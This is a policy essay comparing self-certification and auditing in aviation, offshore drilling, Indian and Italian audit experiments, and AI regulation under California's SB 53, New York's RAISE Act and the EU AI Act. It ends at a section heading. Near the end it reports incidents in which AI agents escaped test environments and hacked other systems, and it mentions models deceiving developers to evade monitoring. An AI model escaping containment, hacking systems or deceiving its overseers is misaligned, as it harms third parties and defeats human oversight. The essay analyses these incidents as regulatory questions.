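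Matching the FAA is also a modest standard, because the FAA issued the certificate for the aircraft with the missing bolts. The agency's better argument is about its inspectors' time. If the final check catches few serious faults whoever does it, the FAA loses little by leaving it to Boeing and sending its own inspectors to earlier stages of production. *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy* (Funk, 2026) reports that Bryan Bedford, the head of the FAA, gave this reason in July 2026. The door-plug accident supports the argument, provided the inspectors do move and have a better way of choosing what to examine than they had in 2024.

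ARs could match the FAA on every finished aircraft and still approve another system like MCAS, because the comparison does not test how well they judge a design. The FAA could not easily run the same kind of test on design work, which takes years and happens once per design. Shepardson (2026), in *FAA restores Boeing authority to certify 737 MAX, 787 planes*, reported that Bedford expected to approve the MAX 7 that summer and the larger MAX 10 by the end of the year. Both are versions of an aircraft that Boeing designed before the 2020 Act, so even a good record for them would be weak evidence of how the Act works on an entirely new design.

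### Offshore drilling after the MMS

In 2010 the Interior Department moved the MMS's revenue collection to a new Office of Natural Resources Revenue and left leasing and safety together in a renamed bureau. It then split that bureau in two, which meant the official in charge of safety no longer ran lease sales. The Bureau of Ocean Energy Management took leasing and environmental review, and the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement took safety and inspections.

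Besides the third-party checks on blowout preventers, the government made safety management systems compulsory for companies in October 2010. In 2013 the safety bureau required accredited outside auditors to lead the audits of those systems. An outside auditor can establish whether a company follows its own system, but the original rule didn't specify what level of risk the system had to achieve.

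It is much harder to say whether drilling became safer. Accident counts are a poor measure because the Gulf has far fewer facilities than it did, which would reduce accidents under any regulator. The MMS oversaw almost 4,000 facilities in the Gulf at the time of the explosion, while the Department of the Interior counted nearly 1,300 offshore structures in December 2025, though the two figures may not define a facility in the same way. Recorded injuries could also rise while the work became safer. Investigators suspected American companies of failing to report many injuries before 2010, and a good safety management system encourages people to report them.

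A long period without another Macondo would not show whether the reforms reduced the risk either. If blowouts on that scale happened once every 40 years on average under the old rules, the chance of none in the 16 years after Macondo would be about 67 percent (e^(−16/40)) even without reform.

The department performed about 11,980 inspections of oil and gas structures in 2025, roughly nine per structure. Like the FAA's 300 audits of Boeing, this count measures effort and does not show whether the inspectors examined what mattered.

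### Leasing and safety together again

On 10 July 2026 the Interior Secretary, Doug Burgum, merged the leasing and safety bureaus into the Marine Minerals Administration. Revenue collection stayed under a different assistant secretary because the department accepted that combining it with regulation could create a conflict of interest.

The department defends the merger mainly as a way to improve efficiency. In its order, it argued that the two bureaus had duplicate leadership, administration and computer systems, although they shared a mission and many offices. It said a single agency could move experts wherever they were needed and consider safety at every stage, from leasing to the removal of old platforms. The Interior Department's *Transition to the Marine Minerals Administration* promises "no regulatory rollbacks", and the order keeps the rules on safety management, blowout preventers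 and third-party verification in force.

Democrats and environmental groups objected that the merger undoes an important reform (Stevenson, 2026, *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger*). Some officials who had studied federal oversight after the blowout agreed. They argued that the changes of 2010 and 2011 had been necessary and that the government should leave them alone (Stevenson, 2026, *'Exceedingly reckless'*).

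The evidence partly supports each side. The department is right that separating the bureaus would not have corrected the errors in BP's permits, because officials missed them for lack of time and training. It also ordered the first stage of the split in May 2010, eight months before the National Commission reported, so it cannot have based that decision on a finished investigation of the blowout. The merger might even improve permit review if one agency can put more engineers on difficult permits.

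The critics have the stronger argument about rules and priorities. The MMS had twice failed to adopt tighter rules that companies opposed, and an agency that also wants more drilling has another reason to give in to them. According to the order, the merger will help advance the administration's "energy dominance" priorities, and the new agency's director is responsible for both those priorities and safety. Keeping revenue separate does not remove this conflict, because an agency can promote drilling without collecting royalties.

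The order gave the new director nine months to finish organising the agency, including "clear internal lines of authority" for enforcing safety and environmental rules. The department therefore merged the bureaus before deciding exactly who could overrule a safety official.

### Whether such reforms last

The survival of the reforms has depended a good deal on their legal form. One Interior Secretary created the MMS by order in 1982, another split it by order, and a third reunited most of it by order, and none of them needed a vote in Congress. The offshore safety rules are harder to remove because the department would need to go through a public rulemaking. The ARs' right to contact the FAA and the ban on interfering with ARs are both in statute, so only Congress can repeal them. The FAA took control over Boeing's airworthiness certificates by administrative decision, and it kept full control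 for less than six years for the MAX and less than four for the 787.

A reform can also take years to take effect. Boeing promised the FAA a safety management system in its 2015 settlement. Congress told the agency in 2020 to make such systems compulsory for manufacturers, the FAA published the final rule in April 2024, and existing manufacturers have until May 2027 to comply. The door plug came off in the meantime. NTSB's *Boeing’s Inadequate ‘Training, Guidance and Oversight’ Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout* (2025) concluded that Boeing's voluntary system was inadequate and lacked formal FAA oversight in the two years before the accident.

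The commercial pressures remained. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2024) obtained a Boeing survey from May 2024, four months after the accident, in which only 47 percent of respondents agreed that schedule pressure did not make their team lower its standards. After the accident, the FAA had limited MAX production to 38 aircraft a month. It raised the limit to 42 in 2025, and by the summer of 2026 it was allowing 47. Bedford told Shepardson that the agency had set out "to be more collaborative in the decision-making process", not to soften its requirements for Boeing.

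Returning authority to a company can be reasonable. A regulator that never does so gives the company less reason to improve and ties up inspectors who might do more good elsewhere. But the decision needs evidence that would have been different if the company had not improved. The FAA's comparison provides some such evidence for routine faults in finished aircraft. The Interior Department's order contains no accident or injury rates. The department asked the Marine Minerals Administration to report by July 2027 on the safety and inspection measures the agency has put in place, but the report need not cover how many people were hurt.

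## Theory and field experiments on self-reporting and paid auditors

Nobody can rerun the certification of the MAX with a different checker, but economists have compared many companies under different rules in other industries, and in one case assigned the rules at random. They have also worked out when a company has a financial reason to report a problem.

### When reporting pays

Suppose a company that cares only about money discovers that it has broken a safety rule. Reporting the breach costs it *c*, including the cost of any delay to its product. If it keeps quiet, it pays a penalty *F* with probability *p*, the chance that somebody finds out. It reports when *c* < *p* × *F*.

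California caps the penalty for an AI developer that breaks its own safety framework at $1 million per violation. *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (Fortune, December 2026) put the company's annualized revenue at about $50 billion, or about $960 million a week. If reporting a breach delayed a release and lost OpenAI 1 percent of one week's revenue, the cost of reporting, *c*, would be about $9.6 million. Even if detection were certain, keeping quiet would save about $8.6 million. With a one-in-ten chance of detection, the penalty would have to exceed about $96 million to make reporting cheaper than keeping quiet.

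The 1 percent is an assumption, since a delay may only postpone sales or may permanently lose customers to a rival. But the exact figure hardly matters because the cap is so low. OpenAI takes in $1 million about every ten and a half minutes.

A regulator can encourage reports by charging less to companies that come forward. Kaplow and Shavell, in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, identified two advantages of such schemes. The agency saves the expense of finding the offenders who report, and those offenders pay a known amount instead of risking a larger penalty. A company facing a $1 million penalty and a one-in-ten chance of detection would have reason to report for a charge of just under $100,000, if reporting had no other costs. In the OpenAI example, however, reporting causes a delay that would lose the company money even if California waived the whole penalty.

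Real companies have more to consider. Customers may punish a concealed problem more harshly than a disclosed one, but only if they learn of it. Ten violations could cost $10 million, slightly more than the delay in the example, if the state detected them all. Liability to customers or victims can be far larger than any fine.

Boeing's position on pilot training shows how much liability can matter. The discounts it had promised Southwest would have cost it between $200 million and nearly $400 million. Its criminal penalty of $243.6 million falls within that range, so the penalty alone might not have made candour worthwhile even if discovery had been certain. The whole settlement was more than $2.5 billion. With that much at stake, silence would have saved Boeing money on average only if the chance of discovery was below roughly 8 to 16 percent. Boeing's staff may not have done this calculation,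 and the settlement was that large only because two aircraft had crashed. But if hidden flaws usually come to light through accidents, and most flaws never cause one, the chance of discovery is small.

The model also treats a company as a single person who knows everything its employees know. The engineer who finds a problem does not pay the fine or lose the revenue, but may risk their career by speaking up. Some speak up anyway out of professional conscience, as the 57 whistleblowers who helped the Senate Commerce Committee suggest, and a model based on money cannot explain why. The model also assumes that the company has already found the problem. If reporting is expensive, a company has a reason not to look, so a duty to disclose bad test results could lead to fewer tests.

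### Companies that report their own violations

Under its Audit Policy, the US Environmental Protection Agency reduces or waives certain penalties for companies that report their own violations and commit to policing themselves, a bargain much like the one in the theory.

In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, Toffel and Short (2011) found that companies which took this bargain later complied better with the rules and improved their environmental performance, and that regulators responded by moving enforcement resources away from them. In a 2008 version of the study, they reported that facilities committed to self-policing had fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution. They found strong evidence of this among facilities with clean records, but none among those with poor records.

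The companies chose whether to report, so those that came forward may have been improving already. The lighter scrutiny also complicates any compliance measure based on inspections, because inspectors who visit less often will find fewer violations. Still, the difference between good and bad past records helps a regulator decide whom to trust. Boeing, which faced 13 FAA enforcement cases by 2015, looked more like the facilities whose promises had no detectable effect.

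Short also studied when promises of self-policing led to better compliance at hundreds of industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act. According to Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Virtue or Else*, Short concluded that monitoring companies worked better than warning them. If that holds in aviation, the FAA's move from fines towards counselling in 2015 may have mattered less than how rarely its staff reviewed the people doing delegated work.

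### The Gujarat experiment

A regulator can require a report from an outside auditor instead of trusting a company's own, but the company usually chooses and pays the auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested what happens when the company does neither. They worked with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, where a 1996 court order required factories with high pollution potential to submit an audit every year. An auditor visited the plant in three seasons, measured pollutants in its wastewater and smoke, and sent the results to the regulator.

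The system's rules were strict on paper. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, limited each team to 15 plants a year and could decertify auditors who filed false reports. No audit firm could serve the same plant for more than three years in a row. But factories paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average for an audit, while the researchers estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees. Some auditors were evidently selling reports without taking all the measurements.

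The study covered 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly placed 233 of them under new rules for the audits of 2009 and 2010, while the other 240 continued under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

- The researchers drew an auditor at random for each plant, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per audit, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
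- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the half of auditors whose readings best matched the repeat checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made unannounced checks at a sample of plants audited under the old rules. Auditors had reported that 7 percent of these plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, the fine solids in smoke, but the colleges found that 59 percent did. Auditors had reported 73 percent of particulate readings as between 75 and 100 percent of the limit, while only 19 percent of the colleges' readings fell in that range. Across all pollutants, auditors had falsely reported 29 percent of readings as within the limit.

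The new rules reduced this kind of false reporting by about 80 percent. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at the same time reported more pollution at plants under the new rules than at plants under the old ones, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors. But auditors under the new rules still placed 39 percent of particulate readings just below the limit, compared with 14 percent in the repeat checks.

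About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary from the economists' own research network, describes this as a 28 percent cut in air and water pollutants, but the detailed results show a clear reduction only in water pollution. A few very dirty plants under the old rules also made the average difference larger. When the researchers capped the most extreme 1 percent of readings, the reduction fell to 0.11 standard deviations and was borderline statistically significant.

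The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because most of the pollution cuts came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from an honest report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70 percent of cases where a plant exceeded a limit more than tenfold, but in fewer than 10 percent of cases where a plant exceeded it by less than 50 percent. More truthful audits seem to have changed behaviour only where the regulator was likely to act on them.

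Every plant under the new rules got all the changes, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers had not randomly withheld it from anyone. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. Auditors who earn more but face no checks can keep the extra money and file the same reports. If the regulator checks auditors but factories still choose them, auditors can still win business by being known as lenient. A randomly assigned auditor will do poor work if the fee does not cover the cost of measuring.

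Regulators, auditors and factories had all told the researchers that audit reports under Gujarat's old system were unreliable. The same reform would have less to correct where most auditors are honest. The trial also lasted only two years, and the researchers warned that the people doing the repeat checks might eventually collude with the auditors.

The regulator was persuaded and approved similar changes in 2012, then introduced them in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), which funds evaluations of development programmes and had supported this one. In August 2025 India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued national rules that require random assignment of environmental auditors, although they also refer to audits that a company commissions itself. The rules leave the size and method of payment to later guidelines. Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement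 monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) notes that nearly half the posts at state pollution boards were vacant, so the boards may lack the staff to act on even accurate reports.

### Random auditors for Italian towns

The closest thing to a replication comes from Italy, where outside accountants audit the finances of every town. Until 2012 the town council, in which the mayor has a majority, chose its own auditor. A 2011 law replaced this choice with a random draw. Each town switched when its auditor's three-year term ran out, between December 2012 and 2015, so researchers could compare towns that switched early with those that switched late. The law did not change the rules on auditors' pay, so the comparison tests the effect of who chooses the auditor, which the Gujarat experiment could not isolate.

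The draw cut the reappointment rate from 57 percent to 1 percent or less. Vannutelli (2022), in *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs*, studied 5,603 towns and found that their budget surpluses rose by 8 percent and their debt repayments by 9 percent. Revenue from the local property tax rose by more than 20 percent, apparently because towns pursued people who had not been paying. The effects were larger where the previous auditor had been eligible for a second term, and came mainly from towns whose new auditor lived at least an hour away.

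Barone, Conti and colleagues (2020), in *Auditors' Conflict of Interest*, studied the same reform and found the opposite. Reported surpluses fell by 34 to 42 euros per resident, and towns showed more of the official warning signs of financial distress. They concluded that towns had begun to report their accounts more honestly. The first digits of the figures in town accounts also moved closer to Benford's law, a pattern that genuine figures tend to follow but invented ones often break, in central and southern Italy, though they found no such change in the country as a whole.

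The studies define a surplus and compare towns differently. Barone and colleagues include towns in autonomous regions that had not adopted the reform, while Vannutelli excludes them because those regions set their own fiscal rules. Most of the fall that Barone and colleagues report comes from the comparison with these towns, which by itself gives a drop of 49 to 86 euros per resident. Among towns that adopted the reform at different times, the estimates range from a fall of 12 euros to a rise of 13. In towns of more than 15,000 people, reported surpluses rose by 23 to 36 euros, although their paper describes this result as a worsening. Vannutelli's finding therefore looks more secure.

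Both explanations could still be partly right. A town's reported surplus depends on its finances and on the honesty of its accounts, and a better auditor may improve the finances while removing exaggerations from the accounts. In Gujarat, the repeat checks let the researchers distinguish cleaner factories from more truthful reports, but the Italian studies had no equivalent checks.

Italy's reform did not fully last. In December 2019 large towns won back the power to choose the head of their audit board.

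### Employees, hired auditors and rare disasters

The results from Gujarat and Italy apply most directly to hired auditors, such as those who lead audits of offshore safety systems. A regulator could choose these auditors, pay them from a common fund and recheck some of their work. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) call for payment arrangements that make AI auditors less dependent on the companies they examine.

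There is less evidence on the effect of payment alone. Duflo and colleagues cite a study in which Strobl and Xia compared two credit-rating agencies that rated the same companies. The companies paid one agency and investors paid the other. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies seemed to have more business at stake. This fits the idea that payment biases judgement, but a company that pays for its rating also chooses the agency, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of payment from the effect of choice.

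Random assignment also needs a large pool of competent auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, and almost 14,000 new auditors joined Italy's list after the reform. Even in Italy, Vannutelli found larger effects where auditors had more expertise, which suggests that a regulator may give up some knowledge in exchange for independence. The loss could be greater in an industry where only a few outsiders understand the technology.

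Employees who certify for their own company are less like the auditors in these studies. An AR works for one employer for years, and a regulator cannot assign Boeing's engineers to other manufacturers at random. But it can recheck their findings without warning. In the Gujarat experiment, engineers repeated a fifth of the readings, whereas in fiscal year 2014 the FAA reviewed 4 percent of the delegated staff at suppliers' sites in the inspector general's sample. The two figures measure different things, but they suggest the FAA could have checked more. Audit firms reported differently under different rules, which is also a reason not to rely mainly on selecting trustworthy people.

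Griffin and Tang, also cited by Duflo and colleagues, found that a credit-rating agency's internal surveillance team judged complex debt products more accurately than the team closer to its business. Because both teams had the same employer, the finding offers some support for separating ARs from managers with commercial targets, as Boeing's reorganisation was supposed to do.

Pollution is much easier to check than the risk of a disaster. A factory pollutes routinely, the law sets a numerical limit, and a second engineer with the same equipment can quickly check whether the first reading was plausible. If 29 percent of readings are false, ten random rechecks have about a 97 percent chance of exposing at least one (1 − 0.71¹⁰). If one safety finding in a thousand is wrong, ten random rechecks have about a 1 percent chance of exposing an error, even if the reviewer always recognises one.

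Some of the facts behind a safety finding are as easy to check as a pollution reading. A reviewer can find out whether a company ran a test, what the result was, or when a blowout preventer was last certified. An unannounced inspection of Boeing's coordination sheets might have revealed the ten-second simulator test.

Judging the probability of a rare failure is harder, because the reviewer has no instrument to measure it and can only offer a second opinion. A bonus for agreeing with that opinion might encourage auditors to share the reviewer's mistakes. Boeing's four-second assumption, for example, followed FAA guidance, so an FAA engineer who rechecked it could have approved it too.

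The Gujarat reforms also dealt with auditors who reported false results when they knew the truth or could have measured it. The reforms would have done little for the MMS officials who approved BP's permits, because those officials were independent of BP but lacked time and training.

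## What the law leaves AI developers to judge for themselves

Gujarat's auditors measured factories against a legal limit, and the regulator could close a factory that broke it. The main laws on advanced AI set no comparable limit. They mostly require developers to say how they will handle severe risks, and then to do what they said.

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. In *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025), DLA Piper expected it to be the broadest public transparency law for AI developers in the United States. New York's RAISE Act is due to follow on 1 January 2027. The European Union's AI Act has one set of rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, and another for "high-risk" systems that do particular jobs, such as screening job applicants. The table compares these laws with how the FAA and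 the MMS worked before the disasters.

| Regime | Who writes the standard | Who tests | Who finds compliance | Who else can check | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAA (737 MAX) | The government | Boeing, with FAA pilots on some flights | The FAA or Boeing's ARs | The FAA, which can inspect records and take back any task | Refusal or loss of a certificate; fines |
| MMS (before 2010) | The government, partly by adopting industry standards | The oil company and its contractors | MMS officials | MMS inspectors | Refusal of a permit; fines |
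| California, SB 53 | The developer | The developer | Nobody, unless the Attorney General sues and a court decides | The Attorney General; employees may report | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | The developer | The developer | Nobody, unless the Attorney General sues and a court decides | The Attorney General and a new state office | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
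| EU, general-purpose models with systemic risk | The developer, within duties set by the Act | The developer, usually with outside evaluators if it signed the Code of Practice | The Commission, if it investigates | The Commission, which can demand documents and test models | Up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; limits on sale |
| EU, self-assessed high-risk systems | The EU, with help from standards bodies | The provider | The provider | National authorities | Up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

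Boeing needed a certificate before airlines could fly the MAX, and BP needed a permit before it could drill. Under the AI rules in the table, a developer can release a model without anyone's approval.

### California's SB 53

SB 53 covers "frontier models", which are trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties fall on developers with annual revenues above $500 million. It addresses catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

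*California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) requires a large developer to write, publish and comply with a safety framework. It must cover ten subjects, including risk thresholds, safeguards, cybersecurity and the use of models inside the company. But the developer only has to describe how it "approaches" each subject. The Act doesn't set a limit on how dangerous a model may be or specify which safeguards are good enough. For example, a developer must describe its approach to using third parties, but it doesn't have to use any.

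In July 2025, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the Assembly committee responsible for the bill, said developers "will be defining their own safety protocols" and would then have to follow them (Bloomberg Law, *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition*, 2025).

SB 53 still changes the law by making these promises binding. An expert group convened by Governor Gavin Newsom had pointed out that a company might not be breaking any law if it released a model in breach of its own safety policy. Under SB 53 it would be. However, the company can change the policy, whereas Boeing's ARs could not change a federal regulation that an aircraft failed to meet. The company must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change, but it doesn't need any official's approval.

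When it releases a model, a large developer must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, and say how much outside evaluators were involved. It may redact trade secrets and security details, but must keep the originals for five years. It must also send summaries of the risks from internal use to the state's Office of Emergency Services, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. The public cannot obtain these internal-use summaries. False or misleading statements are illegal unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith.

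The Act does not require any official to check whether developers follow their frameworks, and it creates no power to inspect developers. The Attorney General can sue, and can investigate under the office's general powers. California Legislature's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for the Assembly, reports that the state's Department of Justice expected to need eight staff (attorneys, analysts, IT specialists and legal secretaries) and budgeted for outside consultants. That estimate was for an earlier version of the bill, under which the department also handled incident reports. Even with that extra duty, the department expected to need fewer staff than the 24 engineers in the FAA office that oversaw only Boeing.

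Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury. But the definition is narrow. Loss of control over a model or theft of its weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring counts only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and clearly increases catastrophic risk. An AI agent that broke into another company's computers would often fall outside all of these categories.

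Employees may know about such an event anyway, and SB 53 protects those who report it if their job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. They can go to the Attorney General or a federal authority if they reasonably believe that the company has violated the Act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it. These protections resemble the right to contact the FAA that Boeing's ARs gained in 2020, and neither law requires employees to report anything.

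Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* says that the law also protects contractors, but the legislature had removed them from the bill. The Act's special protections therefore do not cover the outside specialists a developer hires to attack or audit its models. An earlier version of the bill had also barred developers from using contracts to stop such firms from going to the authorities.

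### How California dropped the audit

Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, had previously written SB 1047, which would have required developers to retain an independent outside auditor. Newsom vetoed that bill in September 2024. In his veto message, he objected that it singled out large and expensive models, whatever their use, and was not based on enough evidence about how AI was developing, but he did not mention audits.

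SB 53 began without an audit requirement. On 16 July 2025, Wiener agreed to add one at the request of Bauer-Kahan's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The committee's analysis for that day, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), reproduces the clause, which would have required large developers to retain an independent auditor at least once a year from 1 January 2030. The auditor would have reported whether the developer had substantially complied with its own framework, and where the framework was too unclear to tell.

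The developer would have had to give the auditor everything reasonably necessary for the audit. The auditor would have needed at least one person with expertise in corporate compliance and one with technical expertise in AI safety, and would have had to send the Attorney General a high-level summary within 30 days. An auditor who broke the rules would have faced a fine of up to $10,000.

The committee compared self-assessment to letting students grade their own exams. It chose 2030 because there were few qualified auditors, and it argued that a legal requirement would help create a market for them.

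The clause was still in the bill on 20 August, when the Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) described the bill's "reporting and auditing requirements". The next day the Business Software Alliance, a software trade group, objected that the bill "prematurely relies on third-party audits". On 29 August the Appropriations Committee removed the clause and, in the same amendment, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. The committee's chair, Buffy Wicks, announced the removal in a single sentence while reading out decisions on a long list of bills, according to CalMatters' transcript.

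Wicks gave no reason. The Appropriations Committee considers what bills cost the state, but developers would have paid for these audits, so cost is not an obvious explanation. She described changes to several of Wiener's other bills as the author's own amendments but did not describe this change that way, which suggests that it was not his idea.

The best evidence of the motive is the second analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, dated 11 September. It lists the loss of the audits among about a dozen changes that narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns", but does not name the opponents who asked for this one. At that day's hearing, Wiener said that he had negotiated amendments with stakeholders and the Governor's administration (transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025)). Those amendments came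 after the audit clause had been removed, so his remark does not show that the administration wanted it removed. The Assembly passed the bill on 12 September, according to FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), and Newsom signed it on 29 September.

San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* overstates what the audits would have achieved when it says they would have ensured that companies followed their own safety plans. Each developer would have chosen and paid its auditor, as factories did under Gujarat's old system. The auditor would not have judged whether the framework was any good, and no audit would have taken place yet.

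The clause about unclear language may have been the greater loss. SB 53 penalises a developer for breaking its own framework, which gives the developer a reason to keep the framework vague. The July version of the bill would have required someone with access to the company's records to tell the Attorney General where the framework was unclear.

The same article says legislators cut the fines for catastrophic incidents from $10 million to $1 million. The July version had three tiers, and $10 million was the maximum for a company that knowingly created a serious danger for a second time. The maximum for a first offence of that kind was already $1 million. For an unknowing violation that endangered nobody, the maximum was $10,000, and a first offender could avoid the fine by correcting the problem within 30 days. The final Act has a single maximum of $1 million and says the amount should depend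 on severity, so it is more lenient than the July version towards the worst repeat offenders and potentially harsher on minor lapses. Only large developers face these fines. The Act places some duties on smaller frontier developers but sets no civil penalty for breaking them.

### New York and the federal government

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 was tougher than SB 53. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, it would have banned developers from releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. A court could then have judged a release by a standard that the developer had not written.

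Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after the legislature agreed to amend it. The amendments dropped the ban and brought most of the text close to California's. According to the Governor's announcement, the maximum penalties are $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. New York kept a shorter deadline for reporting incidents, 72 hours instead of California's 15 days. It also created an office within the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers and publish a yearly report. A permanent office could build the expertise that California's law does not provide for, but this one has no record to judge yet.

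The federal government has mostly tried to restrain the states. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and requesting proposals for a federal law to override them. An executive order cannot by itself repeal a state law. After the November 2026 midterm elections, *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, in the newsletter Transformer, said that strong federal legislation had become much more likely but would still need Trump's signature.

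California's legislature allowed for such a law in SB 53, which does not apply where federal law pre-empts it or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with the federal government. The Office of Emergency Services can also let developers report incidents under a federal rule instead, if that rule is at least roughly as strict. But a federal law that pre-empted the state's rules without replacing them would leave developers bound only by their voluntary promises.

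### General-purpose models in the European Union

The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it, a tenth of California's threshold. Article 55 of the AI Act requires the developers of such models to evaluate them, including with adversarial tests, and to assess and reduce systemic risks. Developers must also report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. These duties have applied since August 2025, but models released before then have until August 2027.

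The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, explains how a developer can meet these duties. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused. A company that does not sign has to show the Commission another adequate way of complying.

Under the Code, as in California, the developer writes a safety framework and decides which risks it will accept. But it must give the framework to the Commission's AI Office, along with a report on each model that explains why the developer considers the risks acceptable. The Commission receives much more than a public summary, and the Code specifies the documents' contents in more detail than SB 53 does.

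The Code also goes further than SB 53 on outside evaluators. Signatories agree to have qualified, independent evaluators test a model for systemic risk before release, in addition to their own tests. A developer can skip outside evaluation only if the model is similar in safety to one that has already passed an assessment, or if the developer searched early and could not find anyone qualified. In the second case, the developer has to account for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. After release, signatories should give enough independent evaluators free access to test the model further.

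The second exception deals with the shortage of auditors more flexibly than California did. It keeps the duty but excuses a developer that can show it tried to find qualified evaluators. Its weakness is that the developer runs the search and decides whether candidates are qualified, at least until the Commission asks. The Code also has the developer select the evaluators, so it does not remove the conflict of interest that the Gujarat experiment addressed by assigning auditors at random.

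The Commission could not enforce these duties for their first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, evaluate models itself or appoint experts to do so, and restrict a model's sale in the EU (The Next Web, August 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*). A fine of 3 percent would be $1.5 billion for a company with a turnover of $50 billion, or 1,500 times California's maximum for one violation. A fine that large could outweigh the cost of delaying a release, which California's usually could not.

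### High-risk systems

The Act's rules for high-risk systems cover sensitive uses such as recruitment, education, credit scoring and policing. They set requirements including good data, record-keeping and human oversight. For most of these uses, the provider checks its own system against the requirements, without needing an outside body to agree. It then signs a declaration of conformity and attaches the CE mark, the EU's general sign that a product meets its rules.

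This is self-certification against requirements that the company did not write, whereas in California the developer also writes the standard. Industry still has a good deal of influence in Europe, as the American Petroleum Institute had over offshore drilling, because companies take part in the standards bodies that are meant to turn the Act's broad requirements into technical detail.

Independent assessment is more common for other systems. Some biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces, need approval from an accredited outside body unless the provider has fully applied the official standards. AI built into products that already need outside approval, such as many medical devices, goes through the product's own approval process. A provider may also decide that a system whose use is on the list is not high-risk, if it documents its reasons.

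The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for the listed uses, partly because the technical standards were late. Europe had intended to rely on these standards, which were to be written by somebody other than the developer.

### The planned investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI

The Commission may soon use its new powers over general-purpose models. Reuters (December 2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. The Next Web (October 2026), in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*, said the Commission had already asked both companies how they contain and test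 their models.

Some lawyers argue that the AI Act does not cover this kind of testing, because the Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. The exemption exists because developers need to be able to study a dangerous model to make it safer. But if it covers these incidents, the Commission would have little authority over a model at a stage when it can already do damage.

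The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory. An agent that hacks someone else's computers has plainly affected the real world, but this may not meet that definition, because nobody intended these agents to escape. The Commission would have a stronger case if the agents were running on models that the companies had already released. Signatories to the Code of Practice agree to manage risks throughout a model's life, including during development, but a voluntary code cannot extend the Act's scope.

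SB 53 explicitly covers risks from internal use, so California has clearer authority than the EU over what developers do internally before release. The EU, however, has far stronger powers to investigate and punish conduct its law covers.

### Why lawmakers let developers write the rules

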